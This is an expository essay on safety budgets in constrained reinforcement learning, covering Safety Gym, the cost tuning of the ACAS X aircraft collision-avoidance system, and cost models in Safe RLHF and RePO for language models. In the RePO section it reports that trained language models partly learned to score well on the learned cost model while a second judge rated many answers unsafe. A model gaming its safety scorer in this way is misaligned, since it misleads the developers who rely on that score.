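The property holds only for policies that reach zero, which is hard to do. *AutoCost* reports that two established methods failed to eliminate violations in Safety Gym even with a limit of zero. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because the agent can never be below a budget of zero. Wagner and colleagues found that the method's performance then depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value.

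SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction, usually three quarters, of the largest cost reduction available in one small step, which leaves room to improve the reward. In simple settings, an idealised version provably converges to zero cost if that is possible. In practice, 98% to 100% of episodes were free of violations on the three easier tasks, but only 66% to 79% were on the four harder ones. One comparison method reached 89% on the hardest task, the goal task with the wheeled robot, but its average reward was negative.

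SB-TRPO's result on that task also shows that the average cost can meet the limit while some episodes exceed it. The average was 18 per episode, which would satisfy the usual limit of 25. But 66% of episodes had no cost, so the remaining 34% must have averaged about 53 unsafe steps each.

When no policy can bring the total to zero, the weights matter again. Wagner and colleagues prove that the idealised method then finds the lowest achievable total. If one policy touches vases for 20 steps per episode and another hits gremlins for 18, the second has the lower total, whatever the gremlins represent.

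The FAA's ceiling on the probability of catastrophic failure is tiny but not zero, and no airliner could fly if the limit were zero. Certified aircraft are therefore a counterexample to the claim that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. The British derivation also gives a stated, if rough, basis for the ceiling. A positive limit can therefore be part of the safety requirement and not just a setting that helps an algorithm learn.

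Ray and colleagues argued that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further reductions make no meaningful difference, and that a budget should represent that point. This supports having a budget but does little to justify setting it at 25 for every robot and task, whether the harm was entering a hazard or hitting a moving object. Wagner and colleagues have evidence that the size of the budget matters. When they raised it from 0 to 15 for older methods, the agents became much less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly while safety clearly fell.

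The aviation ceilings are defensible partly because each applies to harm of a known severity. To justify a positive budget in the same way, a designer would first have to decide what a gremlin represents, and would probably want a much lower limit on contact with gremlins than with vases.

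## ACAS X: an aircraft system optimised on one cost and judged on several measures

In commercial aviation, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and instructs them to climb, descend or level off. Engineers optimised it on a weighted sum of harms that includes near-collisions and unwanted alerts, with a much larger weight on near-collisions. They used this sum to generate candidate designs, then judged each candidate on several separate measures.

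ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry. Both act mainly in the last minute before a possible collision, when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. In this section, an alert is an instruction to the pilot, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Either system can later strengthen an alert to a faster climb or descent, or reverse its direction.

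Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, and changing one rule can have unexpected effects elsewhere. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one update with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. For ACAS X, engineers choose a model of how aircraft move and a cost for each kind of event, and a computer works out when to alert.

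### From a model of flight to a table of costs

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version of ACAS X from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It is a Markov decision process with five state variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they pass, and the current alert, including how soon the pilot will respond to it. They divided each variable into steps, which gives 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23, or about 8.7 million, states.

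Nobody can predict exactly where either aircraft will go, so the model gives each one random vertical accelerations unless its pilot is carrying out an instruction. In this version, pilots start to respond exactly five seconds after a first alert and three seconds after a change to it.

The computer then finds the best action in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass. The cost of each state at that moment is already known. One second earlier, the expected cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The computer repeats this step for each earlier second:

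J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_(k−1)(s′)].

J_k(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s with k steps left, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is over all possible next states s′.

The result is a table with the expected cost of every available instruction in every state. Computing it took less than a minute on one processor core. In flight, the system uses its sensors once per second to estimate the probability of each state, weights each instruction's costs by those probabilities, and selects the instruction with the lowest average cost.

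The agents in Safety Gym learned by trial and error. The method used for ACAS X has the same kind of sum as its objective, but it needs no trials because the designers supply the probabilities.

The optimisation can produce behaviour that no engineer specified. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a delay that surprised many people who had worked on TCAS. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action may be to wait a few seconds and see which one ends up higher, because an immediate alert might be unnecessary or send the pilot the wrong way and have to be reversed.

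### A hundred alerts for one near-collision

Aviation engineers usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos gave this event a cost of 1 and set the other costs relative to it.

| Event | Cost | Number equal to one near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision | 1 | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 | 100 |
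| Reversal | 0.01 | 100 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 | About 111 |
| One second without an alert | −0.0001 | 10,000 seconds would offset one |

Castle's 2014 presentation for the FAA, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, lists the same five values with the signs reversed, because it treats them as rewards. The values are best read as an illustration, since Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose them "somewhat arbitrarily" and the designers later changed the costs many times. The values in the approved system are harder to find. According to Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, the published standard for the airliner version omits the reward function, so readers cannot work out how much weight it gives each outcome relative to the others.

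Using the illustrative values, suppose an alert would reduce the probability of a near-collision from 2% to 0.5%. Ignoring later alerts and the small reward for silence, the expected cost is 0.02 for staying silent and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 for alerting, so the system alerts. If the alert would instead reduce the probability from 0.8% to 0.1%, the expected cost is 0.008 for staying silent and 0.011 for alerting, so the system stays silent even though an alert would make a near-collision eight times less likely.

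An alert is therefore justified only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Over many encounters, the same weighting would justify raising the probability of a near-collision by 0.1 percentage points if this avoided an alert in more than one encounter in ten.

The reward for not alerting can add up to only about 0.004 per encounter, because the model covers only the last 40 seconds before the aircraft pass. At that rate, offsetting a near-collision would take less than three hours without an alert, far longer than any encounter in the model. In practice, the reward leads the system to end an alert that is no longer needed and has little other effect.

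The costs treat one near-collision as equal to 100 alerts, which may seem low. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that a near-collision is an actual collision below one in ten, so the same costs make one collision equal to more than 1,000 alerts. A collision between airliners could kill hundreds of people, while most alerts only disturb a flight.

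However, unnecessary alerts can also cause collisions. Pilots who receive too many may come to distrust the system and ignore a real warning, as Smith (2013) explains in an MIT master's thesis, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary alert may also fly into the path of another aircraft. The model of a single encounter between two aircraft includes neither effect, so the cost of an alert has to represent both.

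Whatever weights are chosen, the optimisation minimises a penalty and has no budget, so any limit has to be set outside it. If twice as many aircraft came close to each other, the optimisation would produce the same table and the expected number of near-collisions would double.

### Nine rounds of adjustment

Holland and colleagues describe how the designers supplied that limit. Over fifteen months they produced nine versions of the airliner system. For each one they chose the costs, computed the table, simulated it, compared the results with those of TCAS, and changed the costs to correct whatever had gone wrong. They measured three things separately:

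- Safety, mainly by the risk ratio. This is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.
- Operational suitability, mainly by how often the system alerts during normal, safe flying and how far those alerts would divert the aircraft.
- Acceptability to pilots, including how often the system reverses an alert or sends an aircraft through the other's altitude.

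They estimated the risk ratio from millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of US air traffic. For most of the other measures, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

The first version of ACAS X already had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS, but it reversed its alerts nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. It also issued 54% more alerts that sent one aircraft through the other's altitude.

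A single total would not have revealed these faults, because the first version's table already had the lowest expected cost under the model. The risk ratio alone would not have revealed them either, because all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS. The designers found the problem because they counted reversals separately and compared the count with its own limit.

The designers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. An infinite cost acts as a prohibition, since no reduction in other costs can offset it. Early versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive kind that require a climb or descent. In response, the designers raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the vertical speed the alert required.

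The next table compares the ninth version with TCAS.

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% lower |
| All alerts | 59% lower |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | 28% lower |
| Reversals | 65% lower |
| Alerts that cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% lower |
| Strengthenings | 6% higher |

The risk ratio fell from 3.60% to 1.48%. The text of the paper also gives a 50% reduction in alerts and a 68% reduction in reversals, but the sizes of these reductions are less certain.

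ACAS X failed the requirement to match TCAS on every measure because it strengthened its alerts more often. Holland and colleagues attribute this to a deliberate choice to start with the mildest alert that should be safe and strengthen it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a disruptive alert and weakens it later. That is a reasonable defence, but it shows that separate measures don't remove trade-offs. People still chose to accept more strengthenings in return for milder first alerts, and others can see that choice and disagree with it because strengthenings were measured separately.

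A weighted sum of costs works well for generating candidate policies. If every weight is positive, then within the model no policy can improve on the one with the lowest sum in one kind of cost without doing worse in another. Designers can move between such compromises by changing the weights. A Lagrangian method does something similar automatically by adjusting its multiplier, but the designers of ACAS X could also add a cost they had forgotten.

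### A second sum for parallel runways

ACAS X's costs suited ordinary flight but not approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. In an earlier round of simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS there, an increase of more than a third. Aircraft on these approaches fly near each other on purpose, and the model used to compute the table did not include such approaches.

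TCAS was itself a poor standard here. Smith reports that it alerts so often on parallel approaches that many pilots switch off its instructions to climb or descend. Such approaches accounted for 92.6% of these alerts around San Francisco over one six-month period.

Smith tuned a version of ACAS X for runways 3,000 feet apart. The system had 46 adjustable parameters, and Smith selected the five that most affected collisions and unnecessary alerts. Testing one combination of values meant simulating 100,000 encounters, so testing every combination was impractical. Smith used a surrogate model, a statistical estimate of how untested combinations would perform based on those already tested. After 40 initial tests, a program chose the combination with the largest expected improvement, tested it and updated the estimate, repeating this process 80 times.

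The program needed a single number to improve, so Smith used another weighted sum:

0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate.

The nuisance alert rate is the share of harmless encounters in which the system alerts. Smith chose the weights after trying several others, and checked the choice by ranking results by hand.

Without any system, 1,429 of the 100,000 encounters would have been near-collisions. The table below compares TCAS with the combination that Smith selected and one that ranked lower on the sum.

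| Design | Near-collisions | Risk ratio | Nuisance alert rate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 7 | 0.0049 | 35.8% | 0.0226 |
| ACAS X, selected | 2 | 0.0014 | 12.9% | 0.0078 |
| ACAS X, not selected | 1 | 0.0007 | 15.3% | 0.0083 |

In these encounters, one near-collision counts as much as about 1,300 nuisance alerts in the second sum. The combination in the last row would have prevented one more near-collision but caused about 2,400 more nuisance alerts, so it ranked lower on that sum.

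That choice may have been right. Both remaining near-collisions developed very slowly at low altitude, where the system is designed to suppress alerts, and Smith argues that an alert there would have been undesirable. But this reason was not part of the sum, and someone had to examine the two encounters to find it.

The search also raised the cost of an alert in the first sum by 50%, to 0.0038. If a near-collision still cost 1, it went from equalling about 400 alerts to about 260, and neither figure is close to the published 100. The search also shrank the optimisation's near-collision zone by 72% horizontally, to 278 feet, while the tests still counted any approach within 500 feet. The designers could safely use an unrealistic definition in the optimisation because they judged the result by the 500-foot definition.

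A design tuned on one set of encounters can do badly on others, so Smith tested the selected version on two further sets. On ordinary approaches without serious blunders, its risk ratio was 0.019, compared with 0.109 for TCAS, and it issued nuisance alerts in 4.2% of harmless encounters, compared with 18.1% for TCAS. On a set with many blunders, it also had fewer near-collisions and nuisance alerts than TCAS, but it strengthened its alerts in 158 encounters, compared with 111 for TCAS.

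### From tuning to approval

By 2014 the main programme was using a similar search. Castle's presentation describes a cycle of about 20 minutes in which software proposed and tested new costs. Analysts compared the best results once a week, and their preferences changed the objective of the next search. The presentation still reports collision risk and alerts in separate charts.

ACAS X did not improve steadily from version to version. On recorded encounters in which TCAS alerted 140,265 times, the ninth version alerted 70% as often, the eleventh 85% and the twelfth 67%, using the same kind of surveillance. A team that looked only at the latest total cost could have missed the setback, because each new set of costs changes what the total means.

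Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, warned that engineers might be unable to understand an optimised table by reading it, which was a new problem for regulators. The safety community would have to trust the method that produced the table, as well as see good results from simulations and test flights.

ACAS X has since gained that acceptance. In their October 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe it as an international standard. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers took part in agreeing on it, and the FAA issued an order with instructions for manufacturers on building compliant equipment. TCAS will remain in use for a long time, so the two systems have to work together.

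The review also describes tests outside the simulator. During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems and gave them data to correct the simulator. Airline pilots later flew with the system across the United States for nine months. That trial led to changes in the warnings that come before an alert and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

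Some requirements are not part of the optimised table. Near the ground, the system adds a further cost to any instruction to descend. If another aircraft has announced that it will climb, the system adds a very large cost to climbing. Designers could write these rules directly instead of searching for weights that produced the right behaviour.

These checks protect against a bad exchange rate better than the sum could, but they are not a table of ceilings. The designers required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS. That requirement sets no maximum number of collisions per flight hour, and it would not exclude a weakness that both systems share.

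### Dependence on the simulator

The tuning loop works only if designers can measure near-collisions, and they do this almost entirely in simulation. The simulators start with two aircraft already approaching each other, which makes near-collisions frequent enough to count. But the resulting risk ratio is specific to the simulated encounters, which may not match those that aircraft meet in service.

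Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, points out that repeated tuning makes this worse. Designers keep changing the costs until the simulated results look good, so the design may depend on the simulator's assumptions. Testing the design in the same simulator would not reveal that dependence. Stroeve therefore argues that regulators need evidence from sufficiently independent methods.

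Validation studies commonly make the doubtful assumption that a pilot starts to respond five seconds after the first alert, then accelerates by a standard amount. Stroeve simulated pilots who varied in whether, when and how strongly they responded, and found that this variation affected the results much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X. The 59% reduction in the risk ratio is therefore good evidence that ACAS X is better when pilots respond as the simulator assumes, but weaker evidence about how many near-collisions will happen in service.

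Earlier studies also often simulated encounters without some sensor errors and corrected the results afterwards. But an error in measured altitude can change which alert the pilot receives, and therefore where the aircraft goes and how the other aircraft's system responds. When Stroeve included such errors in the simulation itself, he often estimated a higher probability of near-collision than the conventional method did.

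Monitoring after approval can correct some of these mistakes. Katz and colleagues explain that both systems broadcast a message whenever they issue an alert, so researchers can quickly find out if alerts are too frequent. Collisions are much harder to learn from because they are so rare. Airliners worldwide fly about 75 million hours a year and have about one mid-air collision per 650 million hours, or one every eight or nine years.

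## Language models: many kinds of harm in one learned cost

The designers of ACAS X assigned each event a cost and changed it when they disliked the results. Chatbot developers can't list every harmful answer and assign each one a cost, so some train a second model to estimate the cost. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Safe RLHF*. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Several of the *Safe RLHF* researchers also worked on Safety-Gymnasium.

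In this setting, one episode is one answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the cost is assigned only after the last token. The expected total cost is therefore the average cost of an answer.

### Two judgements of every answer

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless, so a person asked only which answer is better has to weigh the two qualities against each other. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements from annotators, who first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, terrorism and child abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on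 helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall judgement.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For a given prompt, write y_w for the more harmful answer of a pair and y_l for the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. Training minimises

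L = −E[log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w C(y_w)) + log σ(s_l C(y_l))],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

The first term trains the model to rank answers by harm, because it shrinks as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 100 to both would leave it unchanged. The remaining terms set the zero point. A harmful answer adds about 0.05 to the loss if its cost is 3 and about 3.05 if its cost is −3, so training pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Dai and colleagues derive these terms by comparing each answer with an imaginary one that has zero cost and lies exactly on the boundary between harmful and harmless.

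They first wrote the safety requirement as a cost of at most zero for every possible answer. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and enforced that limit with a Lagrangian method. The limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. Before each later round, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set.

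The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On prompts chosen largely to test safety, annotators judged 53.08% of its answers harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. People also rated the final model as more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties in place of the adjustable multiplier, and none did as well on both helpfulness and safety.

That is a large improvement, but the 2.45% counts an insult and a bomb recipe equally.

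### What the learned cost measures

The 14 categories disappear when the annotator reduces them to one safety label. Severity can survive only in the rankings, and the loss turns those into costs in a particular way. According to the cost model, the probability that people would call answer y more harmful than answer y′ is

σ(C(y) − C(y′)).

A cost difference of 2.2 corresponds to 90% agreement and a difference of 4.6 to 99%. Suppose 99% of people would rank a crude insult as worse than a mild one, and 99% would rank instructions for a nerve agent as worse than instructions for a stink bomb. The cost difference would be about 4.6 for both pairs. It reflects how consistently people rank two answers, which is a poor guide to how much worse one is.

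The budget nevertheless treats costs as amounts. An answer with a cost of 10 uses as much of it as two answers with a cost of 5, although the model's predicted chance of a "harmful" label is over 99% at either cost. Nobody chose this ratio, and annotators ranked only answers to the same prompt, so they never directly compared a rude reply to one user with a poison recipe for another. The relative costs of answers to different prompts depend on the shared zero point and on how the cost model generalises.

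The scale is also far too narrow for ratios like those in aviation, where the weights that best match the ceilings make one crash equal to a million minor failures. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues discouraged extreme values by adding 0.01 times the squared cost to the loss, so a cost of a million would add ten billion to the loss.

A simple harmful-or-harmless classifier would remove the exchange rate, but Dai and colleagues found its output much less effective as a cost signal. Ordering answers by harm lets training favor the less harmful of two answers even when both are harmful or both are harmless.

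### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

The ordering also produces large negative costs, because even when two answers are both harmless, one must get a lower cost than the other. A safe hour of flight in the earlier examples had a cost of zero, but a very safe answer here can have a negative cost, which lowers the average and offsets the cost of a harmful answer.

The next table compares two invented models that each give 1,000 answers.

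| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 990 with a cost of −2 | 900 with a cost of −8 |
| Harmful answers | 10 with a cost of 5 | 100 with a cost of 20 |
| Average cost | −1.93 | −5.2 |
| Average with negative costs set to 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Share of answers with a cost above 10 | 0% | 10% |

With a limit of −3, A fails and B passes, although B gives ten times as many harmful answers, and worse ones. Tightening the limit from 0 to −3 doesn't help, because B's harmless answers are so far below zero.

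In general, if harmless answers have a cost of −M and harmful ones a cost of τ, an average limit of zero permits a harmful share of up to

M / (M + τ).

For B's costs this is 8/28, or about 29%, and it approaches 100% as M grows. With a well-weighted sum of four non-negative costs, crashes could reach at most four times their ceiling. This limit is not guaranteed if costs can be negative.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training against the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a harmless answer counts as zero. Two answers with costs of −10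 and 5 then average 2.5 instead of −2.5.

They compared the methods on two starting models. The cost model and a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, rated answers to partly different sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
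| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The offsetting is clear in the fifth row, where the average cost is well below zero even though the same cost model rates 23% of the answers as harmful. RePO cut that share to under 9% and slightly improved helpfulness over the starting model, whereas Safe RLHF reduced helpfulness. GPT-4 also rated RePO better but judged far more answers unsafe than the cost model did, which suggests that both methods partly learned to score well on the cost model.

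Peng and colleagues designed RePO to achieve zero harm on every prompt, though they concede this is extremely hard, if possible at all. Its penalty weight can rise to a maximum but cannot fall. Since some harmful answers remain, the exchange rate still matters.

Even when costs are never negative, a limit on the average cost only loosely restricts severe answers. The share of answers with a cost of at least τ can't exceed the average divided by τ, so an average of 1 permits almost 10% of answers to have a cost above 10. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that failures can be nearly this frequent and propose limiting their frequency directly. They fine-tune a model on new tasks while requiring that no more than 5% of safety examples get worse by more than a set amount. They report that this method consistently beat earlier defences in tests on three models, with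 harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data.

The method is closer to a ceiling because it limits how often something bad happens. But "worse" means that the model has become less likely to give the approved safe answer. The method therefore counts a large drop in that likelihood on a question about copyright as a failure, but not a small drop on a question about nerve agents.

### Severity labels without severity limits

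*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) added the severity classes that Safe RLHF lacked. Its dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs, which people and AI models labelled together using 19 categories of harm and three severity levels. The last two columns below show the results of a moderation filter that the researchers trained on these labels. "Found" is the share of answers at each severity level that the filter correctly assigned to that level, and "false alarms" is the share of all other answers that it wrongly assigned there.

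| Level | Effects | Response needed | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effects, nothing illegal | Simple personal measures | 47% | 1.17% |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help | 85% | 6.93% |
| Severe | Mass casualties or other disasters affecting whole groups | National or international resources | 64% | 2.65% |

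The boundaries differ greatly from those in engineering. One death is catastrophic in the US military's scheme but usually moderate here. The levels also grade the event an answer concerns, such as a pandemic, not the chance that the answer causes it. A ceiling on severe answers would therefore limit how often the model writes them, which is only indirectly related to how many people are harmed.

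Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to generate prompts ranging from minor to severe and to train the filter. To fine-tune language models, they returned to a single cost model with labels of +1 and −1, whose loss has no term for harm category or severity level. The fine-tuned models beat the original models on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94% of comparisons, but these figures again combine all harms.

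There is some evidence that severity still affects the policy through the learned cost. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of answers and found that the cost rose as the grades got worse, with zero close to the boundary between unsafe and safe grades. The learned cost therefore orders answers roughly by severity, but a budget on the average cost also depends on the sizes of the costs.

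### Separate limits in recent work

A single learned cost was still a standard starting point in 2026. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents it as the basic formulation, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains one cost model for all harm. But *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes language generation as a CMDP with any number of costs. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also gives each constrained objective its own threshold.

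Training against several limits at once also works in practice, at least for simple requirements. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers under separate constraints on correctness, format and the use of whole numbers. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 88.7% correctness, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, which has no such constraints. An older Lagrangian method with the same kind of constraints reached 89.1% but produced longer answers. This is the strongest numerical evidence for separate limits among these studies, but none of the constraints concerns a harm.

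Two studies come closer to grading limits by severity because each sets more than one budget. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets three, two for safety risks and one for uncertainty, and enforces them by applying thresholds to scores instead of retraining the model. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images, with one budget for helping with harmful requests and another for refusing harmless ones, each with its own multiplier. Both costs are probabilities, so neither can be negative and a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one. But the same budget covers all harmful requests, whether they concern a stolen film or a weapon.

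Other researchers distinguish between harms but do not set a separate limit for each. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) calibrates a separate risk score for each category of harm and uses the scores to steer the model away from unsafe answers. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a single reward model to rank violations by severity. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades answers on a four-level scale that combines severity with likelihood, much like a military risk matrix, and reports fewer answers at the highest level after a new kind of safety training. It uses the scale to measure the results of training and sets no maximum for any level.

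None of these studies gives each severity class its own ceiling, and such ceilings appear to be rare or absent elsewhere in the field. A developer could build them from Ji and colleagues' labels by giving each severity level its own budget and a cost signal of 0 or 1. The main obstacle would be recognising severe answers reliably. If the ceiling were one severe answer in 100,000, the filter's false alarms would make a model that never gave a severe answer appear to exceed it by a factor of 2,650, and the multiplier would keep rising needlessly. False alarms are probably less common in everyday use, where most questions are harmless, but they would have to be thousands of times rarer for this ceiling to work.

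Testing a finished model would be easier. By the rule surgeons use for operations without a death, 300,000 answers, none of them severe, would support that ceiling with 95% confidence, and a language model can generate that many much sooner than an aircraft can fly 300,000 hours. The filter would wrongly flag about 8,000 of the answers, few enough for people to check, but it would also miss more than a third of any severe ones.

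## Training with a separate budget for each hazard

A designer can give each hazard its own budget, and train with all the budgets at once, so that reducing one harm does not allow more of another. Each hazard then needs its own cost signal, its own estimator of how much of that cost will follow an action, and its own multiplier.

### One multiplier for each budget

For k hazards, the Lagrangian method works with the expression

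L = J_r(π) − λ_1 (J_c1(π) − d_1) − … − λ_k (J_ck(π) − d_k).

Each bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds one budget, and it is negative when the policy is within that budget. As with a single multiplier, the program alternates between training the policy to raise L and updating each multiplier:

new λ_i = max(0, λ_i + η (J_ci − d_i)).

The step size η is a small positive number. The update for one multiplier uses only the excess for its own hazard.

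Take a Safety Gym button task in which gremlins represent pedestrians. The designer allows 24 steps per episode inside the forbidden circles but only one step of contact with gremlins. Both multipliers start at 0.10, η is 0.01, and the first policy averages 40 steps in circles and 5 touching gremlins. The first update gives

circles: 0.10 + 0.01 × (40 − 24) = 0.26
gremlins: 0.10 + 0.01 × (5 − 1) = 0.14.

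Suppose that after more training with these weights the policy averages 18 steps in circles and 6 touching gremlins. The second update gives

circles: 0.26 + 0.01 × (18 − 24) = 0.20
gremlins: 0.14 + 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.19.

The second policy has at most 24 unsafe steps, so it would meet the benchmark's single budget of 25, and a single multiplier would start to fall. With two budgets, the weight on circles falls while the weight on gremlins keeps rising.

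### Is this another weighted sum?

At each moment of training, the policy still learns from a weighted sum of reward and costs. No fixed set of weights can reproduce a table of ceilings, so it may seem that separate multipliers can't either.

There is some truth in this. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear programme, so if any policy meets all the budgets, a property called strong duality holds. It means that there are optimal multipliers λ_i* with which the highest possible value of L equals R*, the best reward available within the budgets. (Neural networks can't represent every policy, so for them this may hold only approximately.) These multipliers define a single summed budget:

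λ_1* J_c1 + … + λ_k* J_ck ≤ λ_1* d_1 + … + λ_k* d_k.

The best reward under this summed budget is also R*. It can't be lower, because every policy that meets the separate budgets also meets the summed one. It can't be higher either, because if a policy meets the summed budget, the terms subtracted from its reward in L add up to zero or less. Its reward is therefore at most L, which is at most R*.

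But the two problems can have different solutions. In this invented example, the manufacturer has three policies for the flight controller and may choose one at random before each flight. The last two columns give each rate as a multiple of its ceiling.

| Policy | Reward | Hazardous failures | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Under both ceilings, the manufacturer can use Fast and Shortcut on at most a quarter of flights each, for an average reward of 5. The optimal multiplier is 2.5 for each ratio, so the summed budget limits the sum of the two ratios to 2.

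| Cautious, Fast, Shortcut | Reward | Hazardous failures | Crashes | Separate budgets | Summed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 5 | 2 | 0 | Fail | Pass |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 5 | 0 | 2 | Fail | Pass |

All three mixtures are optimal under the summed budget, and the last one crashes at twice the permitted rate.

The right weights also depend on the task. If fuel becomes more expensive and the reward for Shortcut doubles to 20, the best mixture under separate ceilings stays the same, but the optimal multiplier for crashes doubles to 5. A manufacturer that kept the old summed budget would earn the most reward by using Shortcut on half of all flights, with crashes at twice their ceiling. To find the new weights, it would have to solve the problem with separate budgets, which would already give it the policy it wanted. Li, Shu and colleagues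 (2026) argue more generally in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that treating safety as one more weighted objective does not guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the weights.

Such ties cause trouble even when the multipliers are separate. When both equal 2.5, all three policies have the same value of L, so training with the multipliers fixed there could settle on Shortcut for every flight. If the multipliers keep changing, crashes raise the crash multiplier and the policy changes again. The average over all of training can then approach the budgets while the final policy exceeds one of them, as Sengupta and colleagues warned about their warehouse robots. The manufacturer must therefore still test the final policy, or the mixture it intends to use, against every ceiling.

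### Early experiments with separate limits

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) trained a program to choose lane changes on a motorway under constraints for safety, keeping right and comfort. Each constraint could cover its own period of time, such as fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. The program used no multipliers. It removed every action it predicted would break any constraint, then chose the best of the rest, so comfort could not compensate for a breach of the safety constraint.

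The program applied this rule during training as well as afterwards. In a small example, one route gives a reward of 3 but passes through an unsafe state, and two safe routes give rewards of 2 and 1. A program that learns without the constraint starts on the route worth 3, is blocked, and can then reach only the reward of 1. A program that learns with the constraint takes the route worth 2 from the start.

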